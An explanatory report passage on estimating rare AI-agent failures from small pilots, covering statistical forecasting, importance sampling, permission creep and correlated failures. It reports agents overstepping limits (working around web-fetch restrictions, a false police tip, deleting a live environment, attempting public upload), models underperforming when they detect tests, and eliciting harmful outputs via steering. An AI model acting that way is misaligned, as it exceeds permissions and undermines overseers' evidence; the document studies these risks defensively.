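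A pilot of 3,000 cases can't produce an estimate close to that figure. There is a 74% chance that it will have no serious failures, in which case the average loss will be about 10 cents per case and the company will expect to lose $100,000 a year. With one serious failure, the average jumps to $6.77, which implies annual losses of $6.8 million, and more failures would raise it further. The estimates would average out correctly over hundreds of pilots, but the company runs only one, and the most likely result is 21 times too low.

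Reporting the two kinds of cost separately is safer. After a pilot with no serious failures, the company can say that routine errors will cost about $100,000 a year, and that serious failures could cost anything from nothing to $20 million. The second range is wide because the pilot provided so little evidence about serious failures.

Researchers who study rare events run into the same problem when they judge their own methods. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) found that average squared error, a standard measure of accuracy, improved most for the event with the worst estimates. Most of those estimates were far too low, and such errors add little to the average. Overestimates add much more, but the very large ones were too rare to appear in a limited number of repeats. The team switched to measuring how many times too high or too low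 each estimate was, and reported the error that 95% of estimates stay within.

### Measuring how close each case came to failure

Recording each case only as a success or a failure hides how likely it was to fail. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. A request that fails three times in 1,000 will almost certainly pass its one attempt in a pilot and look the same as a request that never fails, though it is much more dangerous.

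*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, defines the elicitation probability as the probability that a model's response to a particular query will show a particular behaviour. The direct way to estimate it is repeated sampling, which means running the same query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears.

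Testing each request only once can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

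Small probabilities also add up across queries. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 10,000 queries that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to fail.

Their main contribution is a way to forecast the riskiest query in a large deployment from a small test. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The theory shows that the upper tails of many different distributions follow one of a few simple patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel pattern, and their "Gumbel-tail" method works as follows:

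1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every query in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Match each to the share of test queries that score at least as high, which for the top score among 1,000 queries is about 1 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of those shares.
5. Extend the line to a rarer share, such as 1 in a million, and convert the score there back to a probability.

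Suppose the refund company tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious failure, and the tenth riskiest has a 0.01% chance. For simplicity, draw the line through those two points alone. Every tenfold increase in the number of requests then multiplies −ln p by three quarters:

| Number of requests | Failure chance of the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
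| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | Forecast |

The company would learn that in a year it will probably receive a request with about a 5% chance of causing a serious failure, although no request in its test was nearly that risky.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on attempts to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude models. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They could then make a forecast from a small set of queries and compare it with the results from a much larger set.

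Forecasts for the riskiest of 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error there was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method, which uses only the top ten scores, underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time. When Jones and colleagues instead fitted a log-normal curve to all the scores, it underestimated the risk 72% of the time. Most queries are nowhere near causing a failure, so a curve fitted to all of them mainly describes the harmless ones.

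In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues chose one harmful sentence for each substance and read its probability directly from the model. This takes much less computation than repeated sampling but ignores every other harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, they used repeated sampling and looked at cases where no query in the test had a failure chance above 50% but one in the larger set did. The method predicted this correctly 75% of the time.

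The largest simulated deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the test, roughly the increase from 1,000 test requests to a year of refunds. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, which a company can rarely be sure of in practice.

### When the test lacks the riskiest kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on more natural data. They took real user messages labelled "toxic" and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

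The paper attributes these errors partly to chance, partly to tails that curve away from a straight line, and partly to rare kinds of input that the test happened to miss. Suppose one refund request in 10,000 comes with a forged court order, and the agent nearly always obeys it. A test of 1,000 requests has less than a 10% chance of including one, while a year's requests will include about 100. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores will all come from ordinary requests, and the line through them will describe only those requests. A better formula will not help if the scores of common inputs carry little information about rare ones.

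Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the formula. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. This could easily backfire, because the error also shrinks if the model becomes as dangerous as predicted. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. To guard against this, their main version blocks any training signal that would raise an input's risk.

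The training method was first tested on a game in which a model must keep a password secret. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. The method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecast each cut it by a factor of less than six. It also made leaks much rarer. In a later check on a harder version of the game, the original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, and the trained model never did.

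In a second experiment, a simple agent had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. The method cut the error by a factor of 14, no better than training the agent to perform well. It did better only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts statistically, which raised the factor to 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

The language models had at most eight billion parameters, small by current standards. The method also needs a large set of inputs for training, including the rare dangerous kinds. A company that already had thousands of forged court orders could test its agent on them directly. The approach makes more sense for an AI developer that expects to make many forecasts from small tests.

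### Making rare failures common

Testers can also measure a rare failure by importance sampling, in which they alter the model so that it fails often and then correct for the alteration. Suppose an altered refund agent pays a fraudster in 200 of 1,000 runs, and each of those 200 outputs is 2,000 times as likely from the altered agent as from the original. The original agent's estimated failure rate is 200/1,000 divided by 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. In practice the ratio varies between outputs, and testers calculate each one from the probabilities that the two models assign to that output.

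Angell and colleagues pushed their models' internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies during each answer. They set the strength of the push automatically, because a weak push produces few failures and a strong one produces failures that the original model would hardly ever make. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could measure a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

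They also used the method to test the effect of wording, by having another model rewrite each harmful request 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. Some rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A company that carefully measured the risk of one phrasing could therefore badly misjudge the risk when the next customer asked for the same thing in different words. Angell and colleagues got better results by measuring many phrasings together to predict the worst risk among phrasings they had held back for testing.

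The method needs some examples of the failure to start from, and these can be hard to get if the failure happens once in ten million runs. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with a procedure they call iterative unalignment. They train a copy of the model to produce the failure more often, guided by a related signal that is easier to measure. If the failure were an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting a database, the signal might be the probability of a delete command. A penalty, adjusted during training, keeps the copy close to the original.

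The penalty matters because a model can usually fail in many ways, and the copy may learn only the easiest. Suppose it learned to pay fraudsters who send fake receipts but almost never those who impersonate a manager. Most estimates would be too low because they would leave out payments to impersonators. Occasionally the copy would pay an impersonator, and that payment would receive an enormous weight and make the estimate much too high.

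Yang and colleagues tested the procedure on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. They used simple events, such as a particular word appearing in a short text, because they could work out the true probabilities by other means. For events rarer than one in ten million on the small model GPT-2, 128 samples after training usually put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For single-word events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the procedure needed less than one 800th of the computing time of ordinary sampling, even counting the time to train the copy.

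The saving disappears when the event is less rare. One test measured how often three given words appear in order, which happened about once in 10,000 texts. The procedure took more than twice as much computing time as ordinary sampling, because most of that time goes into training the copy. The refund company is worried about failures at roughly that rate, so running the unaltered agent many times might well take less computing time.

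### Using these methods on an agent

None of these studies tested a working agent that uses tools over many steps. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that do not reason before replying, Yang and colleagues studied texts of up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and Schwarzer and Niekum's agent moved around a small grid. The statistics apply in principle to any system that behaves partly at random, but using them on the refund agent would be harder in several ways.

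Each run has to start from the same situation. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, the refund agent changes customer records and moves money, so the company would need a copy of its payment system that it could reset after every run. The copy would need realistic orders, receipts and customers who reply to the agent's questions. If it always accepts a payment at the first attempt, the company won't see in testing what the agent does when the real system times out halfway through.

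Repeated runs are also expensive. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, over 30 times the size of the pilot. Even then, 100 runs can't reliably detect a failure rate far below 1%, since a request that fails once in 1,000 attempts will pass all 100 about 90% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by stopping early on requests that are clearly not among the riskiest.

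Importance sampling usually requires access to the model's internal workings. A company that rents a model over the internet generally lacks that access and would have to ask the developer to run the test, but the developer doesn't have the company's refund requests.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. If an agent treats the whole pilot as a test and behaves well throughout, thousands of runs without a failure provide little more evidence of how it will behave after the pilot than the first few did.

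The mix of requests must match real use. The company could sample them from last year's records, which would include Christmas returns and disputes that a short pilot misses. But customers made those requests to human staff, and they may write differently to a machine.

When a failure is too rare for ordinary testing to detect, Kaur recommends tests that better distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose a skilled tester posing as a fraudster would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe agent and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt would then multiply the odds that the agent is safe by nine. By Kaur's calculation, it would take about 4,400 ordinary test prompts to get equally strong evidence that the harm rate is half of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. The tester's success rates here are illustrative. A company would have to know its own tester's rates against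 both safe and unsafe agents, because a tester who beats every agent provides no evidence about which ones are safe.

### Kinds of failure nobody has listed

Forecasting and importance sampling both require someone to define the failure in advance. The refund company can define a large payment to a fraudster as a failure, but it may not anticipate that an agent could email one customer's bank details to another.

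Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. The Good-Turing estimator, a method from the 1950s, estimates this chance by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If six kinds of error each occurred exactly once in the refund pilot's 3,000 cases, the chance that the next case would contain a new kind would be about 6/3,000, or 0.2%. This figure covers minor errors as well as serious ones.

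*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for deciding when to stop testing. The rule uses an upper bound on the chance that the next case will bring a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid however often the company checks it. Ordinary bounds, including 3/n, assume the company fixed the number of cases beforehand. A company that keeps restarting its pilot until it sees no failures will eventually get that result by luck. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a pilot of 3,000 cases has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of ten such pilots will show none is 40%.

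On records of real coding agents, the new method gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checking, and even tighter bounds than an uncorrected one, which is valid only if the data are checked once. Li and colleagues also extended the method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use in a known way, and to tests in which an AI judge labels most of the failures and people check some of them. It is more practical for agents than most of the forecasting methods because it needs only a record of what the agent did and a way to tell one kind of failure from another.

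The method assumes that once a failure has appeared, the developer will fix it or plan for it. If the fix doesn't work, the same failure can return and the bound will not count it. The bound also measures only how often new kinds of failure appear, not how serious they are. A company with a bound of 1 in 1,000 can still expect up to 1,000 of its next million cases to involve a kind of failure it has never seen, unless it keeps fixing new problems as they appear. Any of these failures could be as minor as a misspelt name or as serious as a leaked customer database.

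## Agents gain access, longer tasks and trust after the pilot

After a good pilot, companies tend to connect the agent to more systems, give it bigger jobs and check less of what it does. They often do this through small decisions that nobody treats as a new deployment. The pilot's result becomes steadily less relevant to how the agent is used, even if the software stays the same.

### More permissions

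Suppose the refund agent could read but not change customers' records during the pilot. If a payment bounced because a customer had closed their bank account, the agent passed the case to a person. After the pilot, the company lets the agent update bank details itself. A fraudster who talks the agent into replacing a customer's account number can now collect that customer's refunds.

The 3,000 cases without a serious failure are no evidence about how often the agent will wrongly change bank details, because the system blocked it from changing them during the pilot. In the formula for the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), n must be the number of cases in which the failure could have happened. Here n is zero, and as n approaches zero the bound rises to 100%.

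An organisation would know a little more about how an agent might use wider access if it had recorded blocked attempts during the pilot. An agent that kept trying to edit records it had no reason to touch would be a clear warning. A lack of attempts is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe. Developers normally give an agent a list of the tools it can use, and an agent with no tool for changing bank details may try to change them only once it has one.

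New permissions can also create risks in combination with old ones. An agent can leak customer records by email only if it can both read the records and send emails. Five permissions make ten pairs, and a sixth adds five more. Most pairs are harmless, but a manager who approves the sixth permission will probably consider it on its own.

### Unintended actions on real websites

A restriction helps only if the agent obeys it or cannot get round it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites and servers. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that should have required an access token or a fee, and got round limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government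 agencies.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of these cases. The model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates to 7 October.

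Detecting and reporting the false tip therefore took 81 days, while the refund pilot lasted 56 days. With the same delay, an error on the pilot's first day would have been reported more than three weeks after the pilot ended, when managers might already have approved the expansion.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. A company can therefore have a complete record of a failure and not know about it, because nobody has searched for that kind of failure.

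Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Rijo points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The report is good evidence that such actions happen, but outsiders can't use it to estimate how often.

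Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A pilot of easy tasks may never give an agent a reason to break a restriction that exists only in its instructions. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch this behaviour, though the monitoring would have been more useful before Claude had that access.

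Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test involving much more dangerous work than handling refunds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate does not apply to a refund agent, which has no instruction to break into anything. But if AISI had run the same tests without internet access, the model could hardly have affected anyone outside, and the results would have looked far safer. In other research, AISI warns that models may recognise a test and change their behaviour,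 so good behaviour in a visible trial may not carry over to ordinary work.

### An agent with its operator's access

Agents can also gain permissions that nobody meant to give them. In December 2025, Amazon's Cost Explorer, a service that shows cloud customers what they are spending, was interrupted. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter. According to the report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

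Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change before it takes effect. In this case it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which human error had made broader than expected, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. Amazon denies that this was an AI failure. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and stresses that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon adds that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, and that it now requires peer review for access to live systems.

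The two accounts differ on who was to blame, but both describe access controls that failed to limit what someone could do. For a company interpreting a pilot, that failure matters more than whether Kiro or the engineer made the final mistake. A pilot in which two people approved every change would have shown almost nothing about what Kiro would do with an engineer's full access.

It is less clear whether this was an isolated case. Amazon employees told the Financial Times about a second incident involving another of the company's AI tools, while Amazon says the claim that a second event affected its cloud business is "entirely false". Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference was removed before a meeting about them. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and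 that AI did not cause it. How a company classifies incidents can affect its later decisions, since failures involving excessive access won't count against an agent if the company classifies them all as user error.

### Longer tasks

In the pilot, the refund agent might take about ten steps per case, such as reading the request, finding the order and checking the receipt. Later the company might have it handle whole complaints, which could take 100 steps, including arranging the return, chasing the courier and confirming that the goods arrived.

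If each step succeeds with probability r, the steps are independent and any error ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability rⁿ:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes about one error in 100 steps would succeed in 90% of ten-step cases but only 37% of 100-step cases. To succeed in 90% of the longer cases, it would have to make only about one error in 950 steps.

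This calculation is often too pessimistic because agents can notice and repair their errors. If the agent errs in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and it completes 90% of the 100-step cases. If it repairs half of its errors, it completes 61%.

Errors also tend to cluster in certain cases. Suppose the agent never makes a mistake on half of all requests, which are simple, and errs in 2% of steps on the rest. The average error rate is still 1%, but the agent will succeed in 57% of 100-step cases, compared with 37% if errors were spread evenly. Over ten steps, the success rates would be 91% and 90%, too close for a pilot of 3,000 cases to tell apart reliably. A company therefore has to test its agent on long tasks to learn how well it handles them.

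Agents can cause harm when they try to work around a problem. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents respond to ordinary obstacles such as missing files, inaccessible web pages and wrong settings. Agents built on the best models keep looking for another way to finish the task, which sometimes leads to unsafe or harmful behaviour even though nobody has attacked or tricked them. The paper calls this an "accidental meltdown" and argues that existing reliability and safety tests do not capture it.

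Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from the company's own use of Claude Code, its coding agent. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. Without the check, the task might well have counted as a success, since Claude would have delivered the report.

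This can happen more often in longer tasks. If the agent meets an obstacle in one step out of 100, about 10% of ten-step cases will contain at least one, compared with 63% of 100-step cases. A pilot of short cases therefore mostly tests the agent when it meets no obstacles. A company can learn more from such a pilot by recording how the agent recovered from each obstacle as well as whether it finished.

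*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken by Anthropic customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share must be higher for a refund agent, since many of its cases end with a payment.

The same study suggests that tasks can lengthen without anyone formally deciding to lengthen them. Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, so a company that tracked only its typical task would have missed the increase.

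That increase was smooth across model releases. If better models were the only cause, the increase would probably have come in jumps, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and ambition also played a part. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

### Fewer approvals

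Claude Code originally asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn this off. In Anthropic's study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad action beforehand. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Later figures from Anthropic give this view some support. Users approved 97% of requests to take a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. People seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to a long series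 of small ones.

Supervision may instead have weakened. The Decoder observes that experienced users grant agents more freedom without intervening much more often. They still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and many interruptions had little to do with safety. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns therefore can't show that they catch more of the dangerous errors.

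The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. The study covered people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February was using the agent about five times a day. These people may have been unusually trusting from the start.

Anthropic found a similar pattern among agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of actions on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may set a disproportionate share of complex tasks. Claude also made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true percentages of actions with human involvement may be lower.

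Both interpretations probably describe some users. The more worrying one seems more likely for the refund agent, because a refund to the wrong person looks like any other refund, whereas a mistake in software often shows up when somebody runs the code. If staff stop approving payments one by one, the company has to give them something else to watch, such as unusual amounts or sudden changes of bank details. Otherwise, fewer approvals mean less supervision.

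### When approval becomes permanent

People who routinely approve an agent's requests can end up giving it standing permission. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command, and the share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. Someone who creates a rule to get through a busy afternoon may still have it months later, when the agent has access to more important systems.

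The vendor can also change how agents are supervised. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, an automated check decides whether each action may go ahead, instead of the user. Users who had set their own default kept it, and large business customers initially had to opt in. But a company that ran its pilot with manual approval could still find a few weeks later that an automated check was approving actions in its new sessions.

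The change may well be an improvement. In an Anthropic experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid testers busy with a coding job refused only 13.6%. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Results from ordinary use showed the same pattern. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Even if auto mode is safer, a company that piloted manual approval would need new evidence about auto mode, because its pilot tested a different arrangement.

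### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

Anthropic argues that companies and users are, if anything, too cautious, because models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It calls this a "deployment overhang". Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Almost all turns in Claude Code were far shorter.

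Anthropic acknowledges that the last comparison is loose. METR's figure measures how long a person would need, while the length of a turn measures how long the agent runs. METR also tested the model in idealised conditions, where mistakes had no real consequences, and its estimate is for tasks that the model completes half the time. A company might accept a 50% success rate if it can discard the failures, but not if half of its agent's attempts leave errors in customer accounts.

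The staff figures are better evidence that people can intervene less and still get more done. But they come from software work at the company that built the agent, where users have unusual expertise and can often test the result. They also measure success, so they don't show how much damage the failures did. Models have improved since, and a newer agent may warrant more freedom than the one in the study, but a company should base that decision on how its own agent performs when given more freedom. Anthropic concludes that tests before deployment cannot fully show how autonomously agents will act, and recommends monitoring agents in use.

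### How the changes multiply

Wider permissions, longer tasks and lighter supervision can multiply one another's effects. Suppose the refund agent attempts something seriously harmful in one step out of 10,000. In the pilot, a case takes ten steps, permissions block 90% of the harmful attempts, and reviewers catch 90% of the rest. A serious failure then occurs in about one case in 100,000, so the pilot's 3,000 cases have a 97% chance of including none.

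After expansion, a case takes 100 steps, the agent's permissions block only half of the harmful attempts, and reviewers, who have less time per case, catch 20% of the rest. The longer tasks multiply the failure rate by ten, the wider permissions by five and the lighter review by eight. Serious failures occur in about one case in 250, or 4,000 per million, although the agent is no more likely to attempt something harmful at each step.

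If the company had changed only the review, the failure rate would have risen to one in 12,500, or about 80 failures in a million cases. That would still be costly, but the company would know what caused the increase and could reverse it. This is one reason to require separate approval for each new permission.

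## Shared failures, effects on outsiders and attackers' incentives

Handling more cases can create new risks even if the agent keeps the permissions, tasks and reviewers it had in the pilot. Many agents can fail at the same time, their combined output can overwhelm people outside the company, and a deployment that nobody bothered to attack can become worth attacking. All three risks are invisible or nearly invisible in a pilot because it is small.

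### When many agents fail at once

A correlated failure occurs when many agents go wrong together because they share a model, prompt, data source or trigger. If the refund company runs 1,000 copies of its agent and a new refund policy contains an ambiguous sentence, all 1,000 may misread it on the same morning. The power cut that stalled robotaxis across San Francisco was a shared trigger.

Suppose each of N agents has a probability p of failing on a given day. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two agents' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days. Each agent contributes a variance of p(1 − p) to the number of failures. Each agent also pairs with N − 1 others, and each pairing adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the number of failing agents is therefore:

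Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Take p = 1% and ρ = 0.1. This is a fairly weak correlation. If one agent has failed, the chance that another particular agent fails on the same day is about 11%, instead of 1%. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, shows how far the daily number of failures typically strays from its average:

| Agents | Average failures a day | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.1 |
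|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 32 |

Correlation between agents' failures doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes that number vary more. It has no effect with one agent, because there is no other agent to fail with it, and with ten the difference is hard to notice in an eight-week pilot. With 1,000 agents, the standard deviation is ten times as large as it would be if they failed independently.

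Correlation also makes the number of failures vary widely from day to day. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) gives the same formula for the beta-binomial distribution, which can describe failures whose probability varies from day to day. Under that distribution, 1,000 agents would have no failures on about 65% of days and more than 100 failures on about one day in 40. If the agents failed independently, both kinds of day would be extremely rare. Ten agents would have no failures on 93% of days, compared with 90% under independence, so correlation makes a small pilot look slightly safer on most days.

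A company that sets money aside to cover its agents' losses would need much more per agent if they all shared one base model than if they were independent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates the capital needed to cover an agent's recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. The amount is $2,245 for a single agent. It falls to $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents, because their losses average out, but only to $782 if all 256 share a base model. These figures come from a theoretical model, not recorded losses.

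### How often models make the same mistakes

There is little direct evidence on how strongly the failures of working agents are correlated. Most studies instead give many models the same questions and check whether they make the same mistakes.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

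Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The bracket from the variance formula then gives the number of independent judges who would provide as much information as these nine:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

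The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave maths problems to 67 models, including the leading ones of the time. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared mistake. But Chen also proves that two groups of models can have identical error rates and identical correlations between pairs, and still differ in how often all their models fail together. The variance formula uses only correlations between pairs, so a company can't use it to work out how likely all its models are to fail together.

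*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors, though the comparison is rough because the people were forecasting other things.

None of these correlations can simply replace ρ in the refund company's calculation, because the studies gave every model the same question, whereas the company's agents deal with different customers. Two copies of one model will usually misread the same receipt in the same way, but they fail together only if their cases share something, such as a new receipt format or a trick spreading among fraudsters. The correlation between the agents' failures therefore depends on how often such shared triggers occur, and an eight-week pilot may not include any. The studies are more useful for judging whether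 a company can protect itself by mixing models or having one model check another.

### Agents that influence one another

Agents can also fail together because they react to the same information or to each other. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language-model agents gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Every agent saw an estimate of the asset's true value. When the agents also received ordinary market commentary, they kept the price closer to the true value than the random traders did.

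The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. Pricing errors now grew with the agents' share of the market, reaching five to seven times the baseline when every trader except the market maker was an agent. An organisation that had tested the agents only under ordinary conditions would have had good reason to add more of them.

The false commentary was an extreme case because every agent received the same comments and nothing contradicted them. The researchers also ran each condition only three times. Beating random traders is a weak test, and *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of agents settled on the expected price less well than markets of people.

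In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues measured how strongly the models' trading was correlated after accounting for the gap between price and value. The correlation was stronger between more capable models. Upgrading to a better model could therefore reduce each agent's errors but make the remaining ones more likely to coincide, though the researchers tested this only in finance.

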